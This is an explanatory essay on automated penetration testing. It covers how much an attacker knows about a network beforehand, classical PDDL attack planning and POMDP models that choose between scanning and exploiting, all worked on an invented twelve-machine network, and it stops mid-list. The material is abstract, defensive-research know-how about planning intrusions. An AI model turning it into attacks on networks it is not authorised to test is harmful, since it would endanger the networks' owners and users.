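# Full and partial knowledge of the network in planning models and tests of AI intrusion

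## What can an intruder know about a network before it starts?

In a penetration test, an organisation asks people to break into its own computer network to find weaknesses before a hostile intruder does. The work is slow and good testers are scarce, so researchers have tried to automate it, at first mostly with programs that plan a sequence of attacks and more recently with language-model agents (language models that run commands through tools and read the output). Some of these automated attackers receive a complete description of the target before they begin, while others get little more than an address and have to discover the rest. This choice affects both the mathematics of a planner and the meaning of a test score.

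### From one machine to the next

The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Testers repeat the discovery and attack steps. They look at the machines they can reach, break into one, and then look again from there, because a machine inside the firewall can often reach others that the firewall hides from outside.

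An intruder looks around by running scans, which are actions that return information about a machine or a subnet (a group of machines on one segment of the network) without taking control of anything. Network discovery finds the machines that are switched on and the paths between them. A port scan finds the services running on a machine, such as a web server, and can often identify the operating system and the software version. To find vulnerabilities, somebody still has to compare those versions with a list of versions known to have flaws. A vulnerability scanner makes that comparison automatically, but Scarfone and colleagues warn that it raises many false alarms.

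Scans also take time, and active scans send traffic that can trigger an alert. The results are not fully reliable, because a scan misses any machine that is off at the time, and a careful administrator can make a machine misreport its software.

An intruder uses exploits to break into machines. Skandylas and Asplund (2024), in *Automated Penetration Testing*, treat a vulnerability as a flaw in software that allows unintended behaviour, and an exploit as input crafted to use that flaw for the attacker's purposes. Models of whole networks leave out the details of the input and represent an exploit as an action that gains control of a machine if a particular flaw is present and fails otherwise. An exploit is therefore also a kind of test, since only a successful attack confirms that a suspected vulnerability is real.

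### A network of twelve machines

A small invented network of twelve machines, in three stages of four, illustrates these terms. From outside, an attacker can reach only the first stage, machines 1 to 4. Only one of those four has a flaw that lets the attacker take control of it with exploit A. Controlling that machine lets the attacker reach machines 5 to 8, where again only one is exploitable, and controlling that one lets the attacker reach machines 9 to 12. The attack succeeds when the attacker controls the exploitable machine in the last stage. In this example, the exploitable machines are 3, 6 and 12, which the attacker may or may not know.

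The state is everything true of the network at a given moment that bears on the attack: which machines exist, which can reach which, what runs on each, and which ones the attacker already controls. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) uses a simulator that stores the state as a table with one row per machine. Each row holds the machine's address, operating system, services and processes, the attacker's level of access to it, and a few flags, such as whether the attacker has discovered it and whether it is reachable. Only four entries in a row can change during an attack: the attacker's level of access and whether the machine is compromised, reachable or discovered. The rest are fixed when the simulator generates the network. So most of the state consists of facts that the attacker has to find out during the attack unless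 it knows them beforehand.

An action is anything the attacker can do in one step. Scans and exploits are the main ones, and many models add privilege escalation, which raises the attacker's access on a machine it has already entered. A scan of machine 2 changes only what the attacker knows. Exploit A against machine 3 changes the network itself by bringing machines 5 to 8 within reach. The same exploit against machine 6 achieves nothing at the outset, even if the flaw is present, because the attacker cannot yet reach that machine. In some models, an exploit can also fail by chance when the flaw is present. The simulator that Simon and colleagues extend allows for this by giving actions a probability of success.

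An observation is what the attacker gets back from an action. A scan of machine 2 might show that the flaw is absent, which leaves machines 1, 3 and 4 as candidates but reveals little else about them. The attacker can also learn from failed exploits. In the simulator of Simon and colleagues, each action returns flags for success, connection error, permission error and undefined error, so the attacker learns something different from a connection error than from a permission error. A failed exploit on machine 2 rules that machine out if exploits never fail by chance, but only makes it a less likely candidate if they sometimes do. An attacker with full knowledge of the network can read the state directly and hardly needs observations, except to see whether its last action worked.

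The goal is the condition the attacker is trying to bring about, which in the example is control of machine 12. Simon and colleagues mark two machines as sensitive and require root access (complete administrative control) on both. Skandylas and Asplund set a wider goal, in which the tester tries to discover as much of the target and acquire as many of its capabilities as possible. A map of the network helps an attacker who wants to control one machine, but when discovery is part of the goal, the map already supplies some of what the attacker is supposed to find.

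### Five kinds of prior knowledge

It is tempting to speak of an attacker who "knows the network" as if this were one thing. It is at least five.

The network map shows which machines exist and which can reach each other. Host configurations are the operating system, software, versions and protections on each machine. A vulnerability list gives the known flaws on each machine. Credentials are passwords, keys and anything else that lets their holder log in as a legitimate user would. The route to the goal is which machines to take over and in what order.

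Real intruders can obtain the first four separately. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, catalogues intruders' techniques, and its *Reconnaissance* page has separate entries for gathering network topology, gathering hosts' software and configuration, scanning for vulnerabilities and gathering credentials. Intruders can find credentials in leaked data or buy them on criminal markets, according to MITRE's *Gather Victim Identity Information*. Somebody who buys a login this way has a way in but may know nothing about the network's layout. MITRE's *Gather Victim Network Information* lists other sources for facts about the network as a whole, including direct scanning, phishing and data sets already online.

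The reconnaissance list reasonably has no separate entry for the route, since an attacker normally works it out from other facts or finds it by chance. The designer of a test knows the route from the start, having built the network and put the flaws in it, and can easily give hints about where to go next that would be harder to get outside a test.

Each kind of knowledge can stand alone, as the twelve machines show.

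| What the tester hands over | Its content in the example | What the attacker still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Network map | Three stages of four machines, and how one stage opens the next | Which machine in each stage is exploitable |
| Host configurations | The system, software versions and protections on machines 1 to 12 | Which versions have a flaw, and which machines can reach which |
| Vulnerability list | The flaw is on machines 3, 6 and 12 | Which of the three is reachable first, and where they lead |
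| Credentials | A working login for machine 6 | A way to reach machine 6, and any knowledge of the others |
| Route | Take 3, then 6, then 12 | The means of taking each one |

An attacker that knows a machine's configuration, such as its software versions, must still recall or look up which versions contain flaws. A vulnerability list removes that step. If an agent scores well with the list but badly with only configurations, it probably has trouble matching versions to flaws. If it scores badly in both cases, it may have trouble carrying out the exploit.

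An intruder can use one kind of knowledge to get another. Scarfone and colleagues describe scanners that use administrator credentials to log in to a machine and list its vulnerabilities. In the example, an attacker with both the map and the vulnerability list can work out the route immediately, because every stage has only one way through. Larger networks can contain vulnerable machines that lead nowhere useful, in which case an attacker with a complete vulnerability list still has to find the path.

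An attacker may also start with false beliefs about the network, because an inventory is out of date or a scan missed a machine. *Attack Graph Obfuscation* (2019) is about false information that a defender designs based on the possible attacks on its own network. An attacker given a full description of the network in a test has a second advantage over most intruders, because the description is usually accurate as well as complete.

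### White, grey and black boxes

Testers describe prior knowledge with terms they share with software testing. One definition of *black box testing* in NIST's online glossary is a method that "assumes no knowledge of the internal structure and implementation detail of the assessment object". The entry for *focused testing*, or grey-box testing, replaces "no knowledge" with "some knowledge", and the entry for *comprehensive testing*, or white-box testing, replaces it with "explicit and substantial knowledge".

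These definitions grade how much the tester knows but don't specify what kind of knowledge it is. A test is grey-box whether the tester gets the network map or a single password, though the two are very different for an attacker. The ends of the scale are also less definite than they sound. "Substantial" knowledge is less than complete, although Simon and colleagues describe white-box testing as having complete information. At the other end, a tester with no information might attack someone else's machines, and Scarfone and colleagues have the tester who plays an outsider start with the target's addresses or address ranges.

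The labels also cause disagreement about particular systems. Skandylas and Asplund classify nine earlier works on automated attack by the information each needs about the target and its vulnerabilities, whether for training or for the test itself. They label six white-box, two grey-box and one black-box. The six include a planner by Sarraute and colleagues that treats the state of the target as hidden. However, *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the same approach as assuming no knowledge of the system configurations. Both descriptions could be right if the planner lacks the configurations but has other knowledge, such as a map of the network. The label "white-box" is not enough to settle this because it doesn't specify which kinds of knowledge the planner has.

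The similar-sounding terms "white hat" and "black hat" describe what the defenders know about a test. Scarfone and colleagues use "white hat" for overt tests, in which the organisation's IT staff know that a test is under way, and "black hat" for covert ones, in which only senior management knows. In either kind of test, the attacker could start with full knowledge of the network or none.

### Reading a score

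NIST's documents differ on whether a tester should start with full knowledge. The standard method in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* begins with an analysis "based on full knowledge of the system" to identify potential vulnerabilities, then tests whether an attacker could exploit them. Scarfone and colleagues, by contrast, advise an organisation that wants both external and internal tests to run the external one first, so that the testers don't bring to it inside knowledge that an outside adversary lacks, which would make the test less valid.

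An organisation that wants to find its own vulnerabilities has good reason to give testers full details of its network, because they can then spend their time checking it rather than rediscovering it. If it wants to know how far an outsider would get, it needs testers who know only what an outsider would know. Problems arise when someone uses the result of a full-knowledge test to answer that second question.

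Much of the research on automated attackers gives them full knowledge of the network by default. *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (2017) describes the classical planners as starting from a completely known initial state. Several simulators can hide part of the network from the agent, but Simon and colleagues find that most later research let the agent see all of it anyway. They also point out that an agent trained repeatedly on one network can memorize it, and so know its layout without being given it. Their own simulator generates a new network of five to eight machines for each run to prevent this.

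A test that gives the agent a map of the network can still be realistic in some cases. A malicious employee may already have the map, and a patient intruder may have assembled one. Scarfone and colleagues note that attackers can take as much time as they need, while testers work to a deadline, so the map could stand in for months of quiet reconnaissance. This assumes that the agent could have done the reconnaissance in that time, and testers can't check this if they supply the map.

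A run's information condition is what the tester tells the agent before the run starts. The information effect is the change in score when the tester changes only that condition and keeps the network, the agent and the step budget (the actions, tokens or hours allowed) the same. Suppose an agent reaches machine 12 when it has a map of the network. Without the map, it might scan its way through the stages and arrive a little later, or it might take control of machine 3 and never notice that it could now reach machines 5 to 8. Its score with the map would be the same in both cases.

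## How does a planner attack a network it knows completely?

An attacker that already knows the whole network does not need to scan it. It only has to decide which machines to take over and in what order, a kind of problem AI researchers have studied for decades. Their programs, called planners, search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In classical planning, the planner has complete information about the starting state, and the outcome of every action is certain.

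### Facts, actions and a goal

*From Sands to Mansions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a planning problem by a set of possible facts, a set of actions, an initial state and a goal. A fact is a statement such as "the attacker controls machine 3", and a state is the set of facts that are true. Each action *a* has preconditions, pre(*a*), which must be true before the attacker can use it. Its effects are the facts it makes true, add(*a*), and the facts it makes false, del(*a*). The attacker can use *a* in state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and the resulting state is (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). A plan is a list of actions that leads from the initial state to one in which the goal holds.

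The planner treats anything missing from its list of true facts as false, a convention that *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* states explicitly for networks. This causes no problems if the list is complete. But if nobody has checked machine 8 for flaws, the planner treats it as having none, because the planner cannot record that something is unknown.

Most planners read their problems in a standard language called PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). One file, the domain, describes the actions, while another, the problem, lists the machines, the initial facts and the goal. The same exploits can therefore serve for any network. In PDDL, exploit A might look like this:

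```
(:action exploit_A
  :parameters (?from ?to - machine)
  :precondition (and (controls ?from)
                     (can_reach ?from ?to)
                     (runs_system ?to system_1)
                     (runs_service ?to service_1))
  :effect (and (controls ?to)
               (increase (time) 10)))
```

The names with question marks stand for any two machines. The attacker must control the first machine, the first must be able to reach the second, and the second must run a particular operating system and service. If these preconditions hold, the attacker gains control of the second machine and the total time rises by ten units. The connection comes from the network map, and the system and service come from the host configuration. This style of model has no separate vulnerability list, because a machine has the flaw exactly when it has the right configuration. None of the preconditions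 refers to what the attacker knows.

To attack the network of twelve machines, the attacker starts from its own computer, machine 0. The initial state contains every connection and configuration, and the fact that the attacker controls machine 0. The goal is to control machine 12. The plan uses exploit A three times, from machine 0 against machine 3, from machine 3 against machine 6, and from machine 6 against machine 12, and takes thirty units of time.

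### From a malicious insider to a commercial tool

*Course of Action Generation for Cyber Security Using Classical Planning* (Boddy, Gohde and colleagues, 2005) brought this problem to planning researchers. The attacker in the paper is an employee who wants to read a secret document and can use physical access and deception as well as software. The model has 56 actions, and a typical problem contains 200 to 300 facts about computers, files, locked doors and which colleagues trust each other.

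Each time the planner found an attack, Boddy and colleagues changed the model to block it and ran the planner again. It found seven attacks before the employee had none left, and two more once they made the system administrator a malicious insider as well. The nine plans had between 18 and 44 steps, and each took less than five seconds to find.

In one of these plans, the employee learns the administrator's password by recording network traffic until the administrator logs in. The planner can schedule that login whenever the plan needs it, like any other step, but a real employee would have to wait for it, possibly for a long time.

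Boddy and colleagues wrote their model largely by hand, and the security experts who reviewed it thought a realistic one would need to be about ten times larger. Engineers at Core Security, which sold the penetration-testing tool Core Impact, could take much of their model from the tool. *Attack Planning in the Real World* (Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte, 2013) describes their system, which they first presented in 2010. The attacker in their model comes from outside and uses software exploits. A conversion program turns each exploit's requirements into PDDL actions and the tool's records of the target network into initial facts. The planner then returns a plan, and the tool carries it out against the real machines. The model represents about 300 of the tool's exploits as some 1,800 actions, because an exploit needs a separate action for each operating system it works on.

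Earlier research had tried to build attack graphs, which show every possible sequence of attack steps. These graphs grow exponentially with the number of machines and exploits. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues cite a 2005 survey which found that most programs for building them could only handle networks of fewer than 20 machines. A planner can find one route through the graph without drawing the rest. Their planner took 25 seconds to plan an attack on a simulated network of 480 machines. The slides for a talk also called *Attack Planning in the Real World* (Lucángeli Obes and Sarraute, 2010) give 1.45 seconds for an attack with twenty successive footholds in a network of 120 machines. These times exclude gathering information about the simulated networks, which the tool had already done.

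Hoffmann (2015) reports in *Simulated Penetration Testing* that Core Security had used attack planning commercially since 2010. He advised the company on the tool, whose planner was a variant of his own, so he is well placed to know but not disinterested.

### Five assumptions and a shortest path

Hoffmann found that the Core Security model is much simpler than PDDL allows. It rests on five assumptions:

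1. **Known network graph.** The planner knows which machines can reach which.
2. **Known configurations.** The planner knows what runs on every machine.
3. **Static network.** No action changes a connection or a configuration.
4. **No loss of gains.** Once the attacker controls a machine, it never loses it.
5. **One hop per action.** Each exploit requires control of one machine and gives control of one other.

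Skandylas and Asplund call a PDDL model of this kind white-box because the planner knows the graph and configurations. The other assumptions concern how attacks work, and the one-hop rule already implies that the network is static and that the attacker keeps what it gains. If there is only one goal machine, the five assumptions together reduce planning to finding the shortest path between two points.

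In the example network, the planner first makes a separate copy of exploit A from each machine to every other. With thirteen machines, including the attacker's own, there are 13 × 12 = 156 copies. Each has preconditions about connections and configurations. The planner has all of these facts from the start and no action can change them, so it can check each copy once and discard those that fail. It discards the copy from machine 0 to machine 2 because machine 2 lacks the flaw, and the copy from machine 0 to machine 6 because machine 0 cannot reach machine 6.

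In the copies that remain, the fixed preconditions are always true, so the planner can ignore them. The copy from machine 3 to machine 6 then says only that an attacker who controls 3 can gain 6. An arrow from 3 to 6 can represent this rule, with its length showing the time the exploit takes. If exploit B also works on machine 6 and takes four units instead of ten, a second, shorter arrow connects the same two machines.

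An attacker needs control of only one machine to take the next, and it never loses control of a machine it has taken. A single chain of arrows from machine 0 to machine 12 is enough to reach the goal, and any exploit outside the chain would only add time, so the quickest plan is the shortest path. A standard method such as Dijkstra's algorithm finds this path by working outwards from the start, always extending the shortest route found so far. Here the path is 0, 3, 6, 12.

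This makes the search much smaller. Each of the twelve machines is either under the attacker's control or not, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 possible combinations, but a shortest-path search has only thirteen points to consider. Several goal machines make the problem harder, because routes to different goals can share their early steps. Finding the shortest combination of routes is then a Steiner tree problem, which Hoffmann notes stays tractable as long as the number of goals is fixed.

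Finding shortest paths does not require PDDL. According to Hoffmann, Core Security kept it because using an existing planner saved development time and the model would be easy to extend. The company also added features to the planner so that security staff could see several attacks instead of one.

Passwords would be one such extension. Suppose the attacker can enter machine 6 only with a login stored on machine 2. The attacker then needs both control of machine 3 and the login, and a single arrow cannot represent an action with two such requirements. The insider attacks of Boddy and colleagues depend on combinations like this, so their planner needed a more general search.

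Hoffmann considers the static network a mild assumption. Attackers sometimes change a machine's configuration to make another exploit possible, but they don't usually do this, and a modeller can represent it by treating one machine as two. It is less clear whether the model needs to assume that attackers never lose what they have gained. An exploit can crash its target, and Lucangeli Obes and colleagues say that relying on a planner frees them from this assumption. A planner can handle such losses, but the exploits they print only add to what the attacker controls, and Hoffmann counts their model among those without losses.

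### Scan first, then plan

A classical planner needs a definite value for every fact, and even the owner of a network rarely has them all. Hoffmann says that Core Security's tool, Core Impact, had the network graph, but that nobody could track every machine's configuration when users maintained their own machines. Core Impact therefore scanned the network thoroughly before planning, chose the most plausible configuration for each machine, and gave it to the planner as fact. Hoffmann points out that the tool used no formal or probabilistic model to choose these configurations.

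Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann object in *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* that classical planning requires "costly pre-processes" to reduce the uncertainty. Scanning everything first takes time, and it can also give the planner information that a real outsider could not have. In the example network, someone would have to put a scanner inside to learn the configurations of machines 5 to 12 before the first exploit.

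The scans also leave some uncertainty. In Hoffmann's example, a scan returns the same result for two versions of an operating system. Suppose this happens on machine 3, and exploit A works only on the older version. If the tool rates the older version as more plausible, the planner reports a three-step attack. If it rates the newer one as more plausible, the planner reports that machine 12 is safe, because machine 3 is the only way in. Both reports would be equally definite, even if the evidence for the two versions were almost evenly balanced.

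Errors also accumulate along a route. If the tool has an 80% chance of choosing the right configuration for each of machines 3, 6 and 12, and the errors are independent, the whole plan has about a 51% chance (0.8³) of working.

Core Impact had statistics on how often each exploit succeeded against machines that looked the same in a scan. It combined them with the exploit's running time into a single number, so that an unreliable exploit counted as a slow one. This steers the planner towards reliable exploits, but the plan still has no instructions for what to do when one fails. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues acknowledge that a plan reaches its goal only if every action succeeds. They leave incomplete knowledge of the network to future work, although the 2010 slides call it the attacker's "main liability".

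### Is an all-knowing attacker a useful one?

*Simulated Penetration Testing as Contingent Planning* (Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues, 2018) criticises classical planning but describes classical models as "scalable and simple to obtain". The modeller needs no probabilities, and a penetration-testing tool already stores most of the required facts.

Another reason to give the attacker full knowledge is that it shows the defender the worst case. If an attacker with less knowledge succeeds, their scans and failed exploits can be removed from the attack. As long as these changed nothing on the network, the remaining steps are a valid plan for an attacker who knew everything. The planner's best plan is therefore at least as quick as any attack by a less informed attacker using the same exploits. If the planner finds no plan, the less informed attacker has no way in.

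A defender can use this to choose between fixes. *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* describes a method for finding the fixes that, within a budget, minimise an attacker's greatest possible success, assuming the attacker sees the fixes before choosing its attack. The attacker's actions have chance outcomes in this method, but the defender still prepares for the best possible opponent.

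The guarantee holds only if the model is correct. The search that Boddy and colleagues use can prove that no plan exists, but only for the facts and actions they gave it. Real attackers may know of a flaw that the scan missed or have an exploit that the tool lacks. For this reason, Hoffmann warns that finding no attack does not prove a network safe. A planner working from an incomplete scan has full knowledge of its model but only partial knowledge of the network, so its best attack may fall short of the worst case.

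The other objection is that real attackers don't behave like this. Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues say in *Partially Observable Contingent Planning for Penetration Testing* (2017) that classical methods "model poorly the real world", where the attacker has only partial information. In their 2018 paper, they add that planned attacks should imitate human hackers as faithfully as possible. By that standard, a classical planner makes the attacker look too capable, because the planned attack never wastes time on machines 1, 2 and 4.

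Suppose a defender tries to make reconnaissance harder by adding forty machines without flaws to the first stage of the example network. An outsider would have many more machines to check, but the planner would still return the same three exploits. Classical planning therefore assigns no value to this defence or to hiding software versions from scans. It is much better suited to evaluating fixes that remove an arrow altogether, such as patching machine 3.

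Whether a planner should have full knowledge depends, as it does for human testers, on what the network's owner wants to find out. Core Impact's users seem to have wanted both a search for weaknesses and a realistic intruder. Hoffmann says its planning helped mainly by directing security staff to the most serious weaknesses, but the company's practitioners told him the ideal tool would point out the attacks a real attacker would attempt.

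### Classical planning in 2026

Several recent systems avoid the objection about realism by using classical planning where someone does know the whole network. Wang and colleagues use it to emulate attacks, which means staging them on a test network to see whether security software detects them. The people running the exercise own the network and can list its systems, software, flaws and connections with ordinary inventory tools. Wang and colleagues explicitly set aside planning with incomplete information and distinguish their aim from that of penetration testing, which looks for attack paths in systems the tester may not fully know. They used a language model to convert existing attack tools into more than 5,500 actions and a planner to chain these into attacks based on 250 published reports. Three intrusion detection systems performed notably differently on the results than on older data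 sets.

In *Automated Post-Exploitation Attack Chain Exploration*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2026) plan attacks within a single machine that the intruder has already entered as an ordinary user. Read-only scripts collect data on the machine's users, file permissions, scheduled tasks and software versions, which the system turns into a PDDL problem. The scripts run with the intruder's own limited privileges, so the planner works from facts that a real intruder in that position could also read. The system still scans first and plans afterwards, but this is more realistic than scanning a whole network from the inside. They also combine the planner with a random tree search to produce several attacks in case one fails. In tests that included 291 cloud machines, they report nine previously unknown ways of gaining higher privileges.

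Language models have also begun to write PDDL. In *CVE2AP*, Cui, Scotti and Mirandola (2026) have a language model turn published descriptions of flaws into PDDL actions, then run a planner to check the result and return any errors to the model. At best, 86.9% of the outputs were valid PDDL and 78.6% had a solution. The best score for describing the attack correctly was 93.1%, but a language model did the judging. The program builds the test problem from the actions themselves, so a solution shows only that the steps fit together and doesn't show that they would work on a real system.

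Cui and colleagues tell the language model that the attacker has no prior knowledge of the system's internals, and their sample attack opens with a reconnaissance step. In PDDL, however, that step's precondition is that the system runs the vulnerable software, so the planner can discover the flaw only if the initial state already lists it.

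## How does a planner choose between scanning and attacking when configurations are hidden?

Core Impact's planner assumed each machine had its most plausible configuration. A planner can instead account for uncertainty by giving each exploit a probability of success. It can also track every configuration a machine might have and revise the odds after each scan and each failed exploit, which is more accurate but more complicated and far slower.

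### Exploits as throws of a die

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the planner always observes the current state, but its actions have chance outcomes. A fixed list of actions is not enough, because no one can predict which will work. The planner instead looks for a policy, a rule that gives the best action in every state the attack might reach.

Hoffmann explains how to turn Core Security's classical model into an MDP. The modeller replaces an exploit's preconditions about the target's operating system and services with a single probability that the target meets them. Exploit A, for example, still needs control of one machine and a connection to the next, but it now gains control of the next machine with a probability of, say, 0.3, and otherwise achieves nothing. The model has no scans because it no longer contains configurations for them to reveal. Core Security could have used its existing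 success statistics as the probabilities, so it would not have needed new data.

In the MDP, the planner cannot learn from failure. Suppose exploits A and B both fail whenever a certain protection is on. A real attacker who saw A fail would lower their estimate of B's chance of success, but the planner keeps its original estimate.

Repeated attempts cause a worse problem. The 0.3 chance of success for exploit A is the share of machines similar to machine 3 that have the flaw, so if the first attempt fails because machine 3 lacks the flaw, every later attempt will fail too. The MDP instead treats each attempt as independent. This puts the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds at about 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰), and it means an attacker who keeps trying always gets in eventually.

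Hoffmann's remedy is to let the attacker try each exploit at most once on each target, so the state must also record which attempts are left. With this rule, attacking a network resembles the Canadian Traveller Problem, in which a driver has a road map but doesn't know which roads are blocked, and Hoffmann calls his version the Canadian Hacker Problem. The driver can see that a road is blocked on reaching it, while the hacker has to attempt an exploit to find out whether it works. The hacker also keeps every machine already taken and so never has to backtrack.

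The rule stops the endless retries, but B's probability still doesn't change when A fails. Hoffmann suggests that the planner could rule out other exploits that rely on the same property as a failed one. He leaves open whether anyone could do this with a guaranteed limit on the remaining error. In 2015, he knew of only one published attack-planning model along these lines, by Durkota and Lisý.

### Hidden states and beliefs

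A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) keeps the configurations in the state but hides them from the attacker, who has to infer them from observations. Sarraute and colleagues define it by seven components (the letter Z here stands for their set of observations):

- *S*, the set of possible states.
- *A*, the set of actions.
- *Z*, the set of possible observations.
- *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*.
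- *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*), the probability of observing *o* when action *a* has led to *s′*.
- *r*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the reward for that step, which is negative if the step costs more than it gains.
- *b*₀, the initial belief, which gives every state a probability.

In their model, the target's configuration fully determines what a scan returns and whether an exploit works, so every value of *T* and *O* is either 0 or 1. The attacker is uncertain only because it doesn't know which configuration it faces, and *b*₀ expresses all of that uncertainty.

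After taking action *a* and observing *o*, the attacker replaces its belief *b* with a new one, *b′*, using Bayes' rule:

```
b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)
```

The sum gives the probability of being in *s′* after the action. *O* then weights this by how well *s′* fits the observation, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If a scan's outcomes are deterministic, the attacker rules out every state that contradicts the result and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

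*Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013; first presented at a workshop in 2011) works through a case with eight equally likely configurations. The machine runs one of two operating systems. On either system, its port may be closed, open without the relevant service, open with a sound version of the service, or open with a flawed one. Identifying the operating system leaves four configurations, each with probability 1/4. Finding the port open leaves six at 1/6 each, and finding it closed leaves two at 1/2 each. If an exploit that works on only one of the eight fails, the other seven remain at 1/7 each.

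The planner chooses between scanning and attacking by comparing the value of the beliefs they lead to. The value *V*(*b*) of a belief is the total reward that the attacker can expect from then on if it acts as well as possible:

```
V(b) = max over a of [ r(b, a) + Σ_o Pr(o | a, b) V(b′) ]
```

Here *r*(*b*, *a*) is the average immediate reward of action *a*, and *b′* is the belief that follows from *a* and *o*. A scan always has a negative immediate reward, because it takes time and gains no machine. The planner chooses to scan only if the better decisions this makes possible raise the expected later reward by more than that loss.

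Suppose, in the case with eight configurations, that the attacker has one exploit for the flawed service on each operating system. Control of the machine is worth 100 and each exploit costs 10. If the attacker skips the scan and tries the exploits in turn, it succeeds in two cases out of eight, which is worth 25 on average. It always runs the first exploit and runs the second in the seven cases out of eight where the first fails, so the average cost is 18.75 and the plan is worth 6.25. If the attacker first identifies the operating system, it needs only the matching exploit, and the plan is worth 15 minus the cost of the scan. The scan is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 8.75, the average cost of the second exploit it avoids.

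The workshop paper gives a policy that a POMDP solver found for a machine with four possible exploits, two of which go through the same port. A conventional test would scan the common ports and identify the operating system before attacking. The policy starts by scanning only the shared port, because the two exploits there are the most promising. If the port is open, the attacker immediately launches the exploit for the more common operating system, since identifying the system would take more time than it is worth. If this fails, the attacker tries the other exploit on the same port before scanning the next one.

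### When to stop after a failed exploit

The main example in the 2012 paper by Sarraute and colleagues has one target machine and two exploits. The attacker already controls another machine on the same subnet. Exploit A works on a particular version of one program, and exploit B on a particular version of another. Both also work only if a protection mechanism on the target is switched off.

Each of the two programs can be absent, present without its flaw, or present with it, which makes nine combinations. The protection can be on or off, which doubles that to eighteen. Two more states, one in which the attacker controls the machine and one in which it has given up, bring the total to twenty. The attacker has five actions: the two exploits, a scan of each program's port, and giving up. It gains 100 for controlling the machine, loses 10 for each scan or exploit, and loses nothing for giving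 up.

Suppose a scan has found the port of exploit A's program open. Exploit B then has about a 20% chance of working, so it is worth 100 × 0.2 − 10 = +10. If the attacker tries A first and it fails, B's chance drops to about 5%. Sarraute and colleagues say that B's value is now negative, and at exactly 5% it is 100 × 0.05 − 10 = −5. The best policy is then to give up on this machine.

The drop is large because A most likely failed due to the shared protection, which would also stop B. The following numbers for 100 machines on which the first port is open are invented, but they reproduce both percentages.

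| Configuration | Number at first | Number left after A fails |
|---|---|---|
| Protection on | 75 | 75 |
| Protection off, both exploits work | 16 | 0 |
| Protection off, only A works | 4 | 0 |
| Protection off, only B works | 4 | 4 |
| Protection off, neither works | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

Exploit B works on 20 of the 100 machines at first, but on only 4 of the 80 that remain. The probability that the protection is on rises from 75% to about 94%. None of the scans in the example detects the protection, so the attacker can learn about it only by attacking.

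With the same numbers, an MDP would recommend the worse plan even if it allowed each exploit only once. It would treat the two 20% chances as independent and value trying A and then B at 18. That plan is really worth 6, because the exploits tend to fail together, while stopping after A is worth 10.

The POMDP also needs no special rule against retries. When exploits never fail by chance, a second attempt with A cannot succeed and gives no new information, so the planner never chooses it. Where exploits can fail by chance, as in the simulator of Simon and colleagues, a retry may be sensible. Suppose a machine has the flaw with a probability of 50%, and the exploit works on flawed machines four times out of five. After one failure, the probability of the flaw is about 17%, and with the same reward and cost as before, a second attempt is worth about +3. After two failures, the probability is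 about 4% and a third attempt would lose about 7 on average, so the attacker should stop.

### Where the initial belief comes from

All these decisions depend on the initial belief. Sarraute and colleagues build it for an organisation that tests its own network regularly. They assume that the last test identified every machine's configuration perfectly, and that users may have updated their software since then without telling anyone.

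They represent these updates with Markov chains, in which each version of a program has a fixed daily probability of being replaced by another. In the workshop paper, a program can each day stay as it is, move up one version or jump to the latest one. The modeller writes these probabilities in a table *U*, and the belief about the program after *T* days is *Uᵀv*₀, where *v*₀ describes what the last test found. The 2012 paper adds compatibility rules, because a version of one program may run only with certain versions of another or of the operating system.

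The two-exploit example has three such chains, one for each program and one for the protection. At the last test, the protection was off and both programs had their flaws. After 30 days, the probability that the protection is on has risen above 70%, which is why A's failure lowers B's chance of success so much. A 4% chance each day that somebody switches the protection on, with no chance that anyone switches it off, would produce this figure.

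A small error in the daily probability can reverse the planner's decision. If it were 1% instead of 4%, there would be only a 26% chance that the protection was on after 30 days. If each exploit works on 80% of unprotected machines, as in the table, exploit B would still have a 29% chance of working after A had failed. Trying it would be worth +19, so the attacker should continue.

Sarraute and colleagues estimated these probabilities by hand for the workshop paper's experiments. They describe their later update model as reasonable "but of course still not realistic", and call it the main weakness of their test scenario. The model also assumes that each machine's updates are independent, although they note in the workshop paper that an attacker can infer something about some computers in a network from the configuration of others. For example, administrators who turn on the protection for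 one machine have probably done so for others.

The initial belief also may not represent an intruder's knowledge. A belief built from last month's test report describes a regular tester better than an outsider, who has no such report. Hoffmann wants the initial belief to capture what different kinds of real hackers know, and suggests basing it on the output of common scanning scripts. But he says the question of how to obtain it is "still wide open", and in 2018 Shmaryahu and colleagues also found it unclear how anyone would acquire such models in practice.

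### From one machine to a hundred

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of machines, since a network of |*M*| machines with |*C*| possible configurations each has on the order of |*C*|^|*M*| states. If each of the twelve machines in the example network could be in any of the nineteen conditions of the two-exploit example (eighteen configurations, or under the attacker's control), there would be 19¹², or about 2 × 10¹⁵, states. A classical planner that already knew the configurations would have only 2¹², or 4,096. The POMDP planner also has to consider beliefs, each of which assigns a probability to every one of the 19¹² states.

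In the workshop paper, Sarraute and colleagues gave each machine the fewest possible details, which left three states per machine. With only eight machines, the problem still had 6,562 states and filled a 71-megabyte file, and the solver ran out of memory while reading it.

Their 2012 paper therefore uses POMDPs only for attacks on single machines and combines the results at three higher levels. They call the method 4AL, for its four levels of abstraction:

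1. **The whole network.** The method divides the network into groups of subnets joined in a tree, so that there is only one way into each group from the one before. It starts with the groups furthest from the attacker, calculates what an attack on each is worth, and adds this value to the reward for taking the subnet that leads there.
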